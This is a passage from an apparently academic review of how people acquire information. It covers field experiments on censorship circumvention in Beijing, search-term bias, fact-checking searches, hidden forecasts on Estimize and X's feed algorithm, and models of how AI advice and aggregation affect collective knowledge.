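China blocks many foreign news websites, so giving someone access to them both makes information easier to get and adds sources. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool that bypasses the censorship. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Among students who did not already have such a tool, 313 received only access, 650 received access and encouragement to read foreign news, and 513 received no access.

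Nearly half of the students given access to a tool for bypassing censorship, without encouragement, never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. A summary from Stanford University, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, reports that less than 5 per cent of the students without encouragement used the tool to read foreign news.

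The encouragement lasted four months. Students received newsletters about foreign news outlets, followed by four quizzes with a prize of $2.50 for each right answer. The answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students' time on that website rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. They continued reading foreign news after the quizzes ended, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access after the experiment.

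Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how valuable foreign news was to them. The buying example shows how this could work. A signal of accuracy 0.7 is worth 0.2 to someone with a belief of 0.5. Suppose reading it takes time worth 0.05 and there is a fee of 0.1. A student who wrongly thinks its accuracy is 0.52 values it at 0.02, so she won't read it even if the fee is waived. If the fee is waived and someone also pays her 0.04 to try it, she will read it. Once she learns how accurate it is, she will keep reading without the payment, even if she has to pay the fee.

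Fear of punishment fits the results less well, because a $2.50 prize would hardly overcome it. But habit could explain some of the lasting interest.

Chen and Yang's experiment is good field evidence for endogenous accuracy. Students with the same access learned different amounts because some of them read and others didn't, and since Chen and Yang assigned the encouragement at random, differences in prior interest cannot explain the gap. SCCEI reports that newly exposed students were 42.4 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. But the lower price alone had almost no effect on reading. A model in which people know how good each source is and respond only to its price would have predicted far more reading among the students who received only access.

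Some news reached other students second-hand. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. In Galeotti and Goyal's model, a link passes on everything a gatherer knows, so one gatherer can inform a whole group. At the lower rate Chen and Yang observed, the students who already had access were too few to inform the rest. By their calculations, giving free access to many more students would not change this, but giving all students both access and encouragement would.

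### What people type into a search engine

When people search, the words they choose partly reflect what they already think. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, on how this affects what people learn. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and the future price of gas, and wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned.

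Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 per cent of the search terms leaned towards one side. The lean matched the person's belief more often than chance would produce, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. When 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, although only 8 per cent said they wanted to confirm what they believed. These correlations are modest, since prior beliefs account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how search terms lean at 0.13 and about 12 per cent at 0.34.

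The search terms themselves matter much more. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to enter one of two opposite terms into Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of their terms, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In a laboratory study with 346 students, 52 per cent of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36 per cent of those who had searched for its risks.

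A careful reader would allow for her search terms, just as she would allow for a website's preference for favourable reviews. Favourable pages are stronger evidence when they turn up in a search for risks than in a search for benefits. In a check designed for another purpose, Leung and Urminsky told 251 people that they were looking at the results of a search for the benefits of caffeine, its risks, or both, but showed everyone the same page. The three groups' beliefs did not differ, which suggests that people take search results at face value. In another study, they asked participants before the search to consider how the opposite term might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

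One study measured 751 people's beliefs about caffeine before and after they searched for information on it. Half chose their own search terms, and the other half had to use the balanced term "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who chose their own terms, a person who began one point more favourable to caffeine ended 0.64 points more favourable. Among those who used the balanced term, the figure was 0.55. The slant of people's own terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7 per cent. Narrow searches help to keep people's beliefs apart, but most of the difference remained when everyone saw similar results.

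This is evidence for endogenous bias, because which way a person's evidence leans depends on a choice she makes, partly based on her prior. A model in which everything people gather is right on average cannot produce this. The studies are weaker evidence about accuracy, because Leung and Urminsky measured how far beliefs moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. When they secretly gave people broader results, beliefs changed and people found the results just as useful and relevant. It is hard to establish whether those people were also better informed when the topic is something like whether nuclear energy is good.

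### Searching to check a news story

News stories can be true or false, so researchers can test whether searching online improves accuracy. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, sent Americans popular articles, most within two or three days of publication, and asked whether they were true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. In each of five experiments, the researchers compared people's ratings after they were asked to search online with ratings made without a search.

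The table shows how much searching raised the share of articles that people rated as true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Comparison | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different people | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after searching | 7.1 | 2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As in 2, three to six months after publication | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | As in 2, articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 | 3.0 (not significant) |
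| 5 | Different people, search required | 10.7 | 15 |

In the first experiment, the 5.7-point rise meant people were 19 per cent more likely to believe a false article. In the second, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly rated one as true changed to false.

Searching increased people's belief in true articles as well as false ones. When people searched before giving any rating, their belief in true articles rose more than their belief in false ones, so they became slightly better at telling the two apart. When they had already given a rating, their belief in false articles rose more. Whether searching makes someone more accurate overall therefore depends on when they search and on how many of the stories they check are false.

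In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record what people typed and what Google returned. When people searched about a false article, 38 per cent saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 15 per cent for true articles. About 9 per cent of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77 per cent of these searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". No search with "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63 per cent of searches with both words did.

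Sites that publish false stories often copy each other, so a reader can find the same story on several sites. A reader who treats the copies as independent evidence becomes more confident in the story, even though the copies add no new information.

Prior beliefs may matter less here than skill. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste the article's headline into the search engine. People whose politics matched the article's slant were a little more likely to see unreliable sites, but this result was not significant at the usual level. The experiments support endogenous bias, but the bias seems to come at least as much from how people search as from what they want to find. People who saw only very reliable sites did not become more likely to believe false articles. However, they were not randomly assigned to see those sites, and people who type better searches may also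 be better at judging articles.

A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, had a different result from *Online searches*. In it, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched online. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The ratings were low to begin with, and reliable information may have been easier to find about the videos' claims than about a news story a day or two old.

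### Seeing other people's forecasts first

Search engines mostly lead people to articles, but many websites also show what other users think. On Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share, users could originally see everyone's forecasts before entering their own. The site publishes a consensus, the average of each user's latest forecast. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings releases, using the site's logs to see who had viewed the page of other forecasts.

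Users who had looked at others' earnings forecasts before making their own made slightly smaller errors, by 0.3 to 0.7 cents a share. But the consensus was less accurate when more users had looked. Da and Huang estimate that its error is 3.8 cents larger when everyone has looked than when nobody has, which is more than the median error of 3 cents.

Seeing other people's forecasts can make each person more accurate but the average forecast less accurate. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance around that average. Seeing other forecasts reduces both the individual errors and the variance, so the average gets worse if the variance falls by more. Suppose ten people each have an independent signal of variance 1. If nobody sees another forecast, each person's expected squared error is 1 and that of the average is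 0.1. Now suppose nine of them see the first person's forecast and give it the same weight as their own signal, which minimizes their expected squared error. The expected squared error of each of the nine falls to 0.5, but all ten forecasts now share the first person's error, and the expected squared error of the average rises to 0.325.

This can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly. If each person sees all the earlier forecasts and combines them correctly with her own signal, the tenth forecast has an expected squared error of 0.1, the same as the average of ten blind forecasts. The average of all ten forecasts has a higher error, 0.171, because it counts the early signals many times. Much of the harm therefore comes from averaging forecasts that already include the earlier ones.

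Users chose whether to look at other people's forecasts, so those who looked may have had less information of their own. To rule this out, Da and Huang worked with Estimize in 2015 to hide other people's forecasts from randomly selected users. They compared each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see the others. The blind consensus was more accurate in 62 of 103 releases. If the two were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to blind forecasts would occur about one time in 40.

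In a pilot with 13 releases, users who had forecast without seeing others' forecasts could revise immediately after seeing them. The consensus of the original blind forecasts was more accurate than the revised consensus ten times, less accurate twice and equally accurate once, but most of the differences were tiny. Its error was smaller by a total of about 3.2 cents over the ten releases where it was more accurate, and larger by about the same total over the two where it was less accurate. The pilot therefore shows that hiding forecasts often helps, but not that it reduces the average error.

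Estimize was convinced and began hiding forecasts from all users in November 2015. Before the experiments, its consensus was more accurate than that of Wall Street analysts 56.7 per cent of the time. In the year after the change, the figure for the same stocks was 64.1 per cent. Since the change applied to the whole site, there was no comparison group, and other developments may have contributed to the improvement.

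This evidence supports neither endogenous accuracy nor endogenous bias. Hiding others' forecasts changed how much of their error forecasters had in common. Individual forecasts became slightly less accurate, but their average improved. Da and Huang know which pages users opened on the site but not how much research they did elsewhere, so they cannot tell whether people do less research when they expect to see a consensus. Hiding forecasts does seem to affect participation, since users who reached the page were more likely to submit a forecast if they couldn't see the others'.

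### What feeds show and what people think

In a feed, people see posts they never searched for. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that added other posts and changed the order. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks that summer.

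The share of posts from news organisations was 15.5 percentage points, or 58 per cent, lower in the algorithmic feed. The share from political activists was 5.9 points higher, and the share with conservative content was 2.9 points higher.

Attitudes changed less. Among users who began on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions, enough to take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalties and their hostility to the other party did not change. Among users who began on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no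 significant effect on any of these attitudes.

The null result for switching off the algorithmic feed matches earlier work. Gauthier and colleagues describe a study, published in 2023, in which academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones during the 2020 US election. The content changed substantially, but the researchers detected no effect on attitudes. More drastic changes have had some effects. In a study on X, moving posts that expressed hostility to political opponents up or down the feed affected how users felt about the other party. In a 2018 experiment, people who stopped using Facebook became less polarised.

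The distinction between accuracy and bias does not fit these outcomes. Policy priorities have no true value, so a shift towards conservative ones is not an error in the models' sense. But the X experiment shows that a ranking system can move many people's starting opinions in the same direction. Under the DeGroot rule, if everyone's starting opinion shifts by the same amount, the consensus shifts by that amount too, whoever has the most influence.

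### Do users still choose?

A critic could argue that costly information acquisition is the wrong way to model feeds. In these models, a person decides whether information is worth acquiring, but someone scrolling through a feed receives whatever the platform has selected. On this view, a modeller should give each person a free signal and let the platform set its accuracy and slant.

Users still choose how much time to spend, which accounts to follow and what to search for, but the X experiment provides some evidence that the ranking affects how long they read. Before the experiment began, 76 per cent of users were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent had actively chosen the chronological one. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were more engaged with the platform than those who stayed on the chronological feed.

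The accounts that users followed are more informative, because users have to decide to follow them. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. There was no comparable rise for liberal accounts. Gauthier and colleagues also found that, after the experiment, posts from conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched than in those of people who had not. Only a few hundred users provided these data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the estimate is roughly right, users' decisions about whom to follow, which the platform influenced, would keep affecting what they saw after it stopped ranking their posts.

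Gauthier and colleagues argue that this helps explain why switching the algorithm off has no effect, since users keep following the accounts they found through it. But the lack of an effect on attitudes is weak evidence for this explanation, because even in the critic's model people remember the signals they have received, so switching the algorithm off would not restore their earlier beliefs. Most users who began on the chronological feed had also chosen it, and they may react differently to ranked posts. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not change the results, but the groups could still differ in unmeasured ways.

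The data on accounts also fit two explanations. The algorithmic feed may have persuaded people to take an interest in conservative activists, or it may have made it easier to find accounts they would have liked anyway. The effects on attitudes seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, which fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, models in which people spend effort to gather information still describe this behavior well, and the platform's ranking affects how much effort it takes to find each source.

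The reply is stronger for searches, because the words people type affect the results they get. Leung and Urminsky's participants saw different pages when they entered different terms, and Aslett and colleagues' participants were far more likely to see unreliable sites when they pasted in a headline. The critic is right about posts that people only glance at. Those are better treated as free signals whose slant comes from the ranking.

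The Beijing experiment and the X experiment suggest a model in which initial beliefs are partly given and partly the result of gathering information. In both, something people did not choose, a quiz prize or a feed setting, led them to sources they then chose to keep using. Models with costly information usually assume that agents know from the start which sources exist and how good they are. Under that assumption, a few weeks of exposure should not change which sources people use later.

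## Platforms that disclose others' choices or supply answers

A platform's operator can change how much users research for themselves by changing what the platform shows them. A crowdfunding site, where many small investors finance a project, can show visitors who has already invested. Visitors may then copy earlier investors instead of researching the project, as later agents do in the buying example. A chatbot can weaken users' incentive to investigate further by answering their questions.

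### Hiding earlier choices

*The Wisdom of the Crowd When Acquiring Information Is Costly* (Glazer, Kremer and Perry, 2021) studies what a crowdfunding site should disclose if its operator wants investors as a group to do as well as possible. It finds that the operator should hide some information in some periods. An earlier version, *Crowd Learning without Herding* (2015), sets out the model in full. Investors arrive one at a time, know their place in line and see only what the operator shows them. The operator sees who invested, but not how much research anyone did or how the project turned out.

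Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Investing in a sound project or refusing a flawed one has a payoff of 1, and a mistake has a payoff of 0. Doing research reduces the payoff by 0.1. Research finds a flaw with probability 0.5 if the project is flawed, and never if it is sound. Anyone who finds a flaw refuses, and anyone who does research and finds none invests. Each search that finds no flaw doubles the odds that the project is sound, so over five such searches the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8, 0.889, 0.941 and 0.970.

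If an investor believes the project is sound with probability μ, research raises their chance of deciding correctly by 0.5 × (1 − μ). This covers the cost of research only while μ is at most 0.8. If the site shows every choice, the first three investors do research (the third is indifferent) and everyone after them copies. If the project is flawed, there is a 1/8 chance that all three miss the flaw and later investors keep investing in it.

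The operator would like more research, because later investors benefit from it too. If each investor counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, one more search is worth ten times as much to the group as to the investor who does it. Research is then worthwhile up to a probability of 0.98, so six investors should do research.

The operator can't simply ask the fourth investor to do research and tell everyone to refuse once somebody finds a flaw. The fourth investor would infer from the request that nobody had found one yet. He would put the probability that the investment is good at 0.889 and invest without doing the research.

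The site can keep later investors researching by showing the first two choices but hiding the next three until the fifth investor has decided. The fourth and fifth investors then know only that the first two found no flaw, so they put the probability that the project is sound at 0.8 and are willing to do research. After that the site discloses everything, and research stops. If the project is flawed, all five miss the flaw with probability 1/32.

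Hiding choices can hurt later investors. If the third investor finds a flaw, the next two still pay for research and may invest in a project that the operator knows is bad. This harm grows as the operator becomes more confident, because it must hide more bad news to keep investors uncertain. In the example, the harm from persuading a sixth investor exceeds the benefit, so research stops one investor earlier than it would if the operator could give orders.

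Glazer and colleagues show that the operator can avoid this problem if evidence for and against is equally strong, as in the buying example. The agent then can't infer from a request to do research which answer is ahead, so her belief stays at 0.5 and she is willing to buy a signal. The operator can keep everyone researching until it is confident and then announce the answer. Estimize used a simpler rule when it hid all other forecasts from users until they had made their own.

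A profit-seeking operator may have different aims. In Sato and Shimizu's *Value of History in Social Learning* (2025), a company sells access to the record of earlier choices and can also influence how informative people's free private signals are. Suppose each signal either reveals the truth or is useless. Only people with useless signals value the record, so the company wants signals to fail often, but not so often that the record is uninformative. If each sale counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the company earns most when 76 per cent of signals are useless, whereas buyers do best when none are. Buyers take their signals as given, so the model can't show whether the record would also discourage them from doing research.

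### Advice that replaces effort

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study people who choose how much effort to put into learning. Each person needs general knowledge that is the same for everyone, such as how different kinds of investment work, and knowledge of her own situation, such as how much risk she can take. The model represents each as an unknown number, and an estimate is right if it is within 1 of the true value. In the simplest version, a person gets a payoff of 1 if both estimates are right and 0 otherwise.

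A person's effort makes her estimate of her own situation more precise and adds a little to a public record of general knowledge, which the next generation uses. Her contribution to the record is too small to affect anyone noticeably, so she ignores it when she chooses her effort. General knowledge also goes out of date, because the true value drifts. An AI system gives her advice about her own situation but adds nothing to the public record.

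A person's return to effort is her chance of being right about the general question multiplied by how much effort improves her chance of being right about her own situation. Greater general knowledge therefore raises effort, but better AI advice lowers it, because extra precision is worth less to someone who already has a precise estimate.

The table shows long-run results for one example. People start with a precision of 1 about their own situation, each unit of effort e adds 1 to it, and effort costs e²/2. The general value drifts with a variance of 0.25 per generation. Pooled effort adds ten times as much precision to the public record as one person's effort adds to her own estimate, except in the last column, where it adds a hundred times as much.

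| Precision of AI advice | Effort | Chance of being right about the general question | Chance of being right about own situation | Payoff | Payoff with better pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.585 | 0.659 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.646 | 0.776 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.630 | 0.816 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.515 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.277 | 0.529 |

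Moderately accurate advice helps, but very accurate advice eventually leaves people worse off than no advice. If advice with a precision of 8 suddenly becomes available, the first generation's payoff rises from 0.585 to 0.83, because it still has the general knowledge that earlier generations built up. Later generations add almost nothing to that knowledge, and the payoff eventually falls to 0.277.

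Better pooling raises the payoff in every row, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove that it always does. The same effort produces more general knowledge, which gives people more reason to make an effort.

In this example, knowledge declines gradually as advice improves. It can also collapse suddenly if the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly effort responds to its return, is high enough. If general knowledge is already very low and its precision falls to a quarter of its previous level, the return to effort halves, while the effort needed to maintain the lower level falls to a sixteenth. At an elasticity of 4, halving the return cuts effort to exactly a sixteenth. At a higher elasticity, effort falls further and knowledge shrinks towards zero.

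When the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge disappears once the accuracy of advice passes a collapse threshold, however much a society starts with. Below the threshold, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and better advice raises the amount it needs. In a large community with the same drift and an elasticity of 10, better advice gradually lowers the long-run chance of being right about the general question to about 0.81, and any further improvement takes it to zero.

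Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar suggest that a regulator could add noise to the advice. If knowledge were low, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely, so that people had to learn for themselves, and later allow it up to the best accuracy. In a very large community with an elasticity of 10, that accuracy is about 91 per cent of the collapse threshold, so the regulator would have little room for error.

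### A system trained on people's beliefs

AI systems also learn from what people write, which may reflect earlier AI output. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such a system to a DeGroot network. Each person receives one free signal at the start and no later evidence, so starting opinions are exogenous. The system takes a weighted average of people's current opinions, using fixed training weights, and mixes it with its own previous output. People then average their neighbours' opinions and the system's output. The best possible consensus is the plain average of the starting opinions.

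Suppose one group is twice as large as another, and people are five times as likely to listen to a member of their own group as to a member of the other. In proportion to the majority's size, its starting opinions should have a combined weight of 0.667 in the consensus. Without AI they have 0.759, because the minority listens to the majority more than the majority listens to the minority. The table shows the majority's weight in the consensus when an AI system gives the majority a training weight of two-thirds and keeps either 10 per cent (fast updating) or 90 per cent (slow updating) of its previous output each round.

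| Weight people give the system | Fast updating | Slow updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in both groups | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| 0.05 in the majority, 0.8 in the minority | 0.794 | 0.724 |

The slow system improves on conversation alone in both cases, but the fast one makes the consensus worse when the minority relies on it heavily and the majority hardly uses it. A slow system keeps most of its first output, an average of people's opinions before they talked, whereas a fast one soon replaces that with averages of opinions that already reflect the network and the system's own influence.

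A designer rarely knows exactly how divided a society is or who will rely on the system. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues ask whether any training weights would improve learning across a wide range of such conditions. They prove that practically no weights do if the system updates faster than a threshold speed, but that a range of weights does if it updates more slowly. Even with slow updating, the weights have to be in this range. In the example, if both groups rely on the system equally, any training weight above 0.8 on the majority makes the consensus worse than it would be without AI, at every speed.

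They also compare a single global system with local systems that each specialise in one topic. Suppose each group has evidence about a different topic, people without evidence start at zero, and the true value is 1. The example's network then reaches about 0.76 on the majority's topic and 0.24 on the minority's. With the slow global system from the first row of the table, it reaches 0.69 and 0.31. With two slow local systems, each trained only on the group with evidence on its topic, it reaches about 0.96 and 0.85 if each group gives a weight of 0.3 to the system for its own topic and 0.2 to the other.

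The proof shows that, in general, replacing local systems with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, because one set of training weights can't favour the informed group on both topics. Some of the local systems' advantage in the example comes from assuming that people who know nothing start at zero, because the global system counts those zeros as evidence. If uninformed people could start without an opinion, as in the model by Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, this advantage would probably be smaller.

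### What the two models can explain

The network model takes starting beliefs as given, so people have the same evidence whether or not an AI system exists. The model can show whose evidence counts for too much, but not whether AI leads people to gather less. In the model with effort, starting beliefs result from the evidence people gather, so it can show how much evidence they produce. It can't show whether an AI system favours a majority, because it assumes that people are identical and that the public record combines their contributions perfectly.

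The network model's results could change if people chose how accurate to make their signals. The slow system in the first row of the table raises the minority's combined weight from 0.241 to 0.310. In Kumar's model, people with more influence choose more accurate signals. If the same were true here, each minority member's signal would become about 18 per cent more accurate and each majority member's about 6 per cent less accurate. The training weights would therefore affect how much research each group does as well as how much influence it has.

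### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia since chatbots

Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer website for programmers, is the best-studied example of a shared record that chatbots might replace. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the team found the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

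More recent work by Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, shows which questions have disappeared, using over two million questions from 2020 to 2025. Among questions about the programming language Python, the share of basic ones fell from an average of 33 per cent before ChatGPT to about 7 per cent three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Topics that already had many questions lost share, and the decline in easy questions was concentrated in those topics. No similar shift occurred in an earlier comparison period.

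This pattern fits the idea that people stop asking when a chatbot already has the answer. It also suggests that the loss of general knowledge is smaller than the fall in activity, since the archive probably answers many easy questions on popular topics. But the figures are shares, so if the total number of questions fell by more than about 72 per cent over the period, the number of advanced questions fell too.

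*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compares users' behaviour in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. After the release, people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more. Their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and the person who had asked the question was less likely to accept them. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers but asked as many questions as before.

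Evidence from other sites is mixed. Kim and colleagues report that views and edits fell more for Wikipedia articles that overlapped with ChatGPT's answers. On Reddit, newcomers posted more in forums about factual topics.

These studies measure what people share in public, which is only part of what they find out. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats or company documents. The public record shrinks either way, but the loss would be smaller if AI companies trained their systems on those chats and passed the knowledge on to other users.

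### Does AI access make people learn less?

A randomised experiment can test this more directly. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

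Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than students without it, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the other group, which averaged 50.0 per cent. Students with access spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The gain lasted among students who used AI to explain ideas or discuss their work, and faded among the 9 per cent of AI users who had it write for them. However, students chose how to use AI, so other differences between these groups may explain part of the gap.

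The result contradicts the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar less than it might seem to. In their model, AI does harm because people reduce their effort, but the time limit left students little room to cut back, and the two groups spent equally long on the task. Students most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts, which are general knowledge. In the model, better access to general knowledge always helps, and only advice about a person's own situation replaces effort.

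The experiment shows that AI can make an hour of study more productive, an effect the model leaves out. Evidence from other settings varies. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI did much worse when later tested without it.

### Objections to the collapse model

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model contains only identical people who make an effort to solve their own problems. Real societies also have experienced people who maintain and pass on knowledge for its own sake, as grandmothers do in evolutionary accounts of human longevity. If some people keep adding to the record no matter how good AI advice becomes, general knowledge can't fall to zero.

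Even a modest number of such experts makes a large difference in the example. If they add 0.5 units of precision to the record in each generation, about 30 per cent of what everyone else contributes without AI, the payoff rises from 0.598 without AI to 0.724 when the advice has a precision of 4. It is still 0.724 at a precision of 8, compared with 0.277 without the experts. But experts' contributions may depend on other people's effort. On Stack Overflow, Kim and colleagues found that people who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers after ChatGPT's release. This may be because there were fewer questions to answer.

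Kallel and El Louadi question the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AI already adds to it, for example in protein structure prediction and mathematics. It can also make it easier to turn a private solution into something others can use, as when a developer has it document a fix. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider AI that produces new general knowledge at a fixed rate. General knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. If AI's contribution grows as its advice improves, the result can reverse. In the example, people are better off with a precision of 4 and better pooling (0.781) than with a precision of 2 and the original pooling (0.630).

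Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that the remedy is practical, because no company has a reason to make its product less accurate. They would rather improve how people pool their knowledge. They add that people have predicted mental decline from new technologies since Socrates warned about writing, and that these predictions have generally been wrong. They concede that this record is weaker evidence about AI, because AI can replace reasoning as well as memory.

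Another problem is that advice does not always discourage research. In the model, each extra unit of precision is worth less than the one before, so good advice always lowers the return to research. This may not be true when people face a simple choice and their own research could not change their minds by itself. In the timing experiment by Aycinena and colleagues, the promise of free information led such people to buy more information.

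The most important unknown is the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar do not estimate. It has to exceed 4 for a sudden collapse. Dean and Neligh's ball experiment, in which a reward 19 times as large raised accuracy only from 67 to 75 per cent, allows a rough guess. If accuracy comes from a normally distributed impression whose precision is proportional to effort, effort rose about 2.4 times while its marginal return rose about elevenfold, an elasticity of about 0.4. The elasticity may be much higher for people at home, who can stop reading altogether, than for these students, who had already come to a laboratory to do the task.
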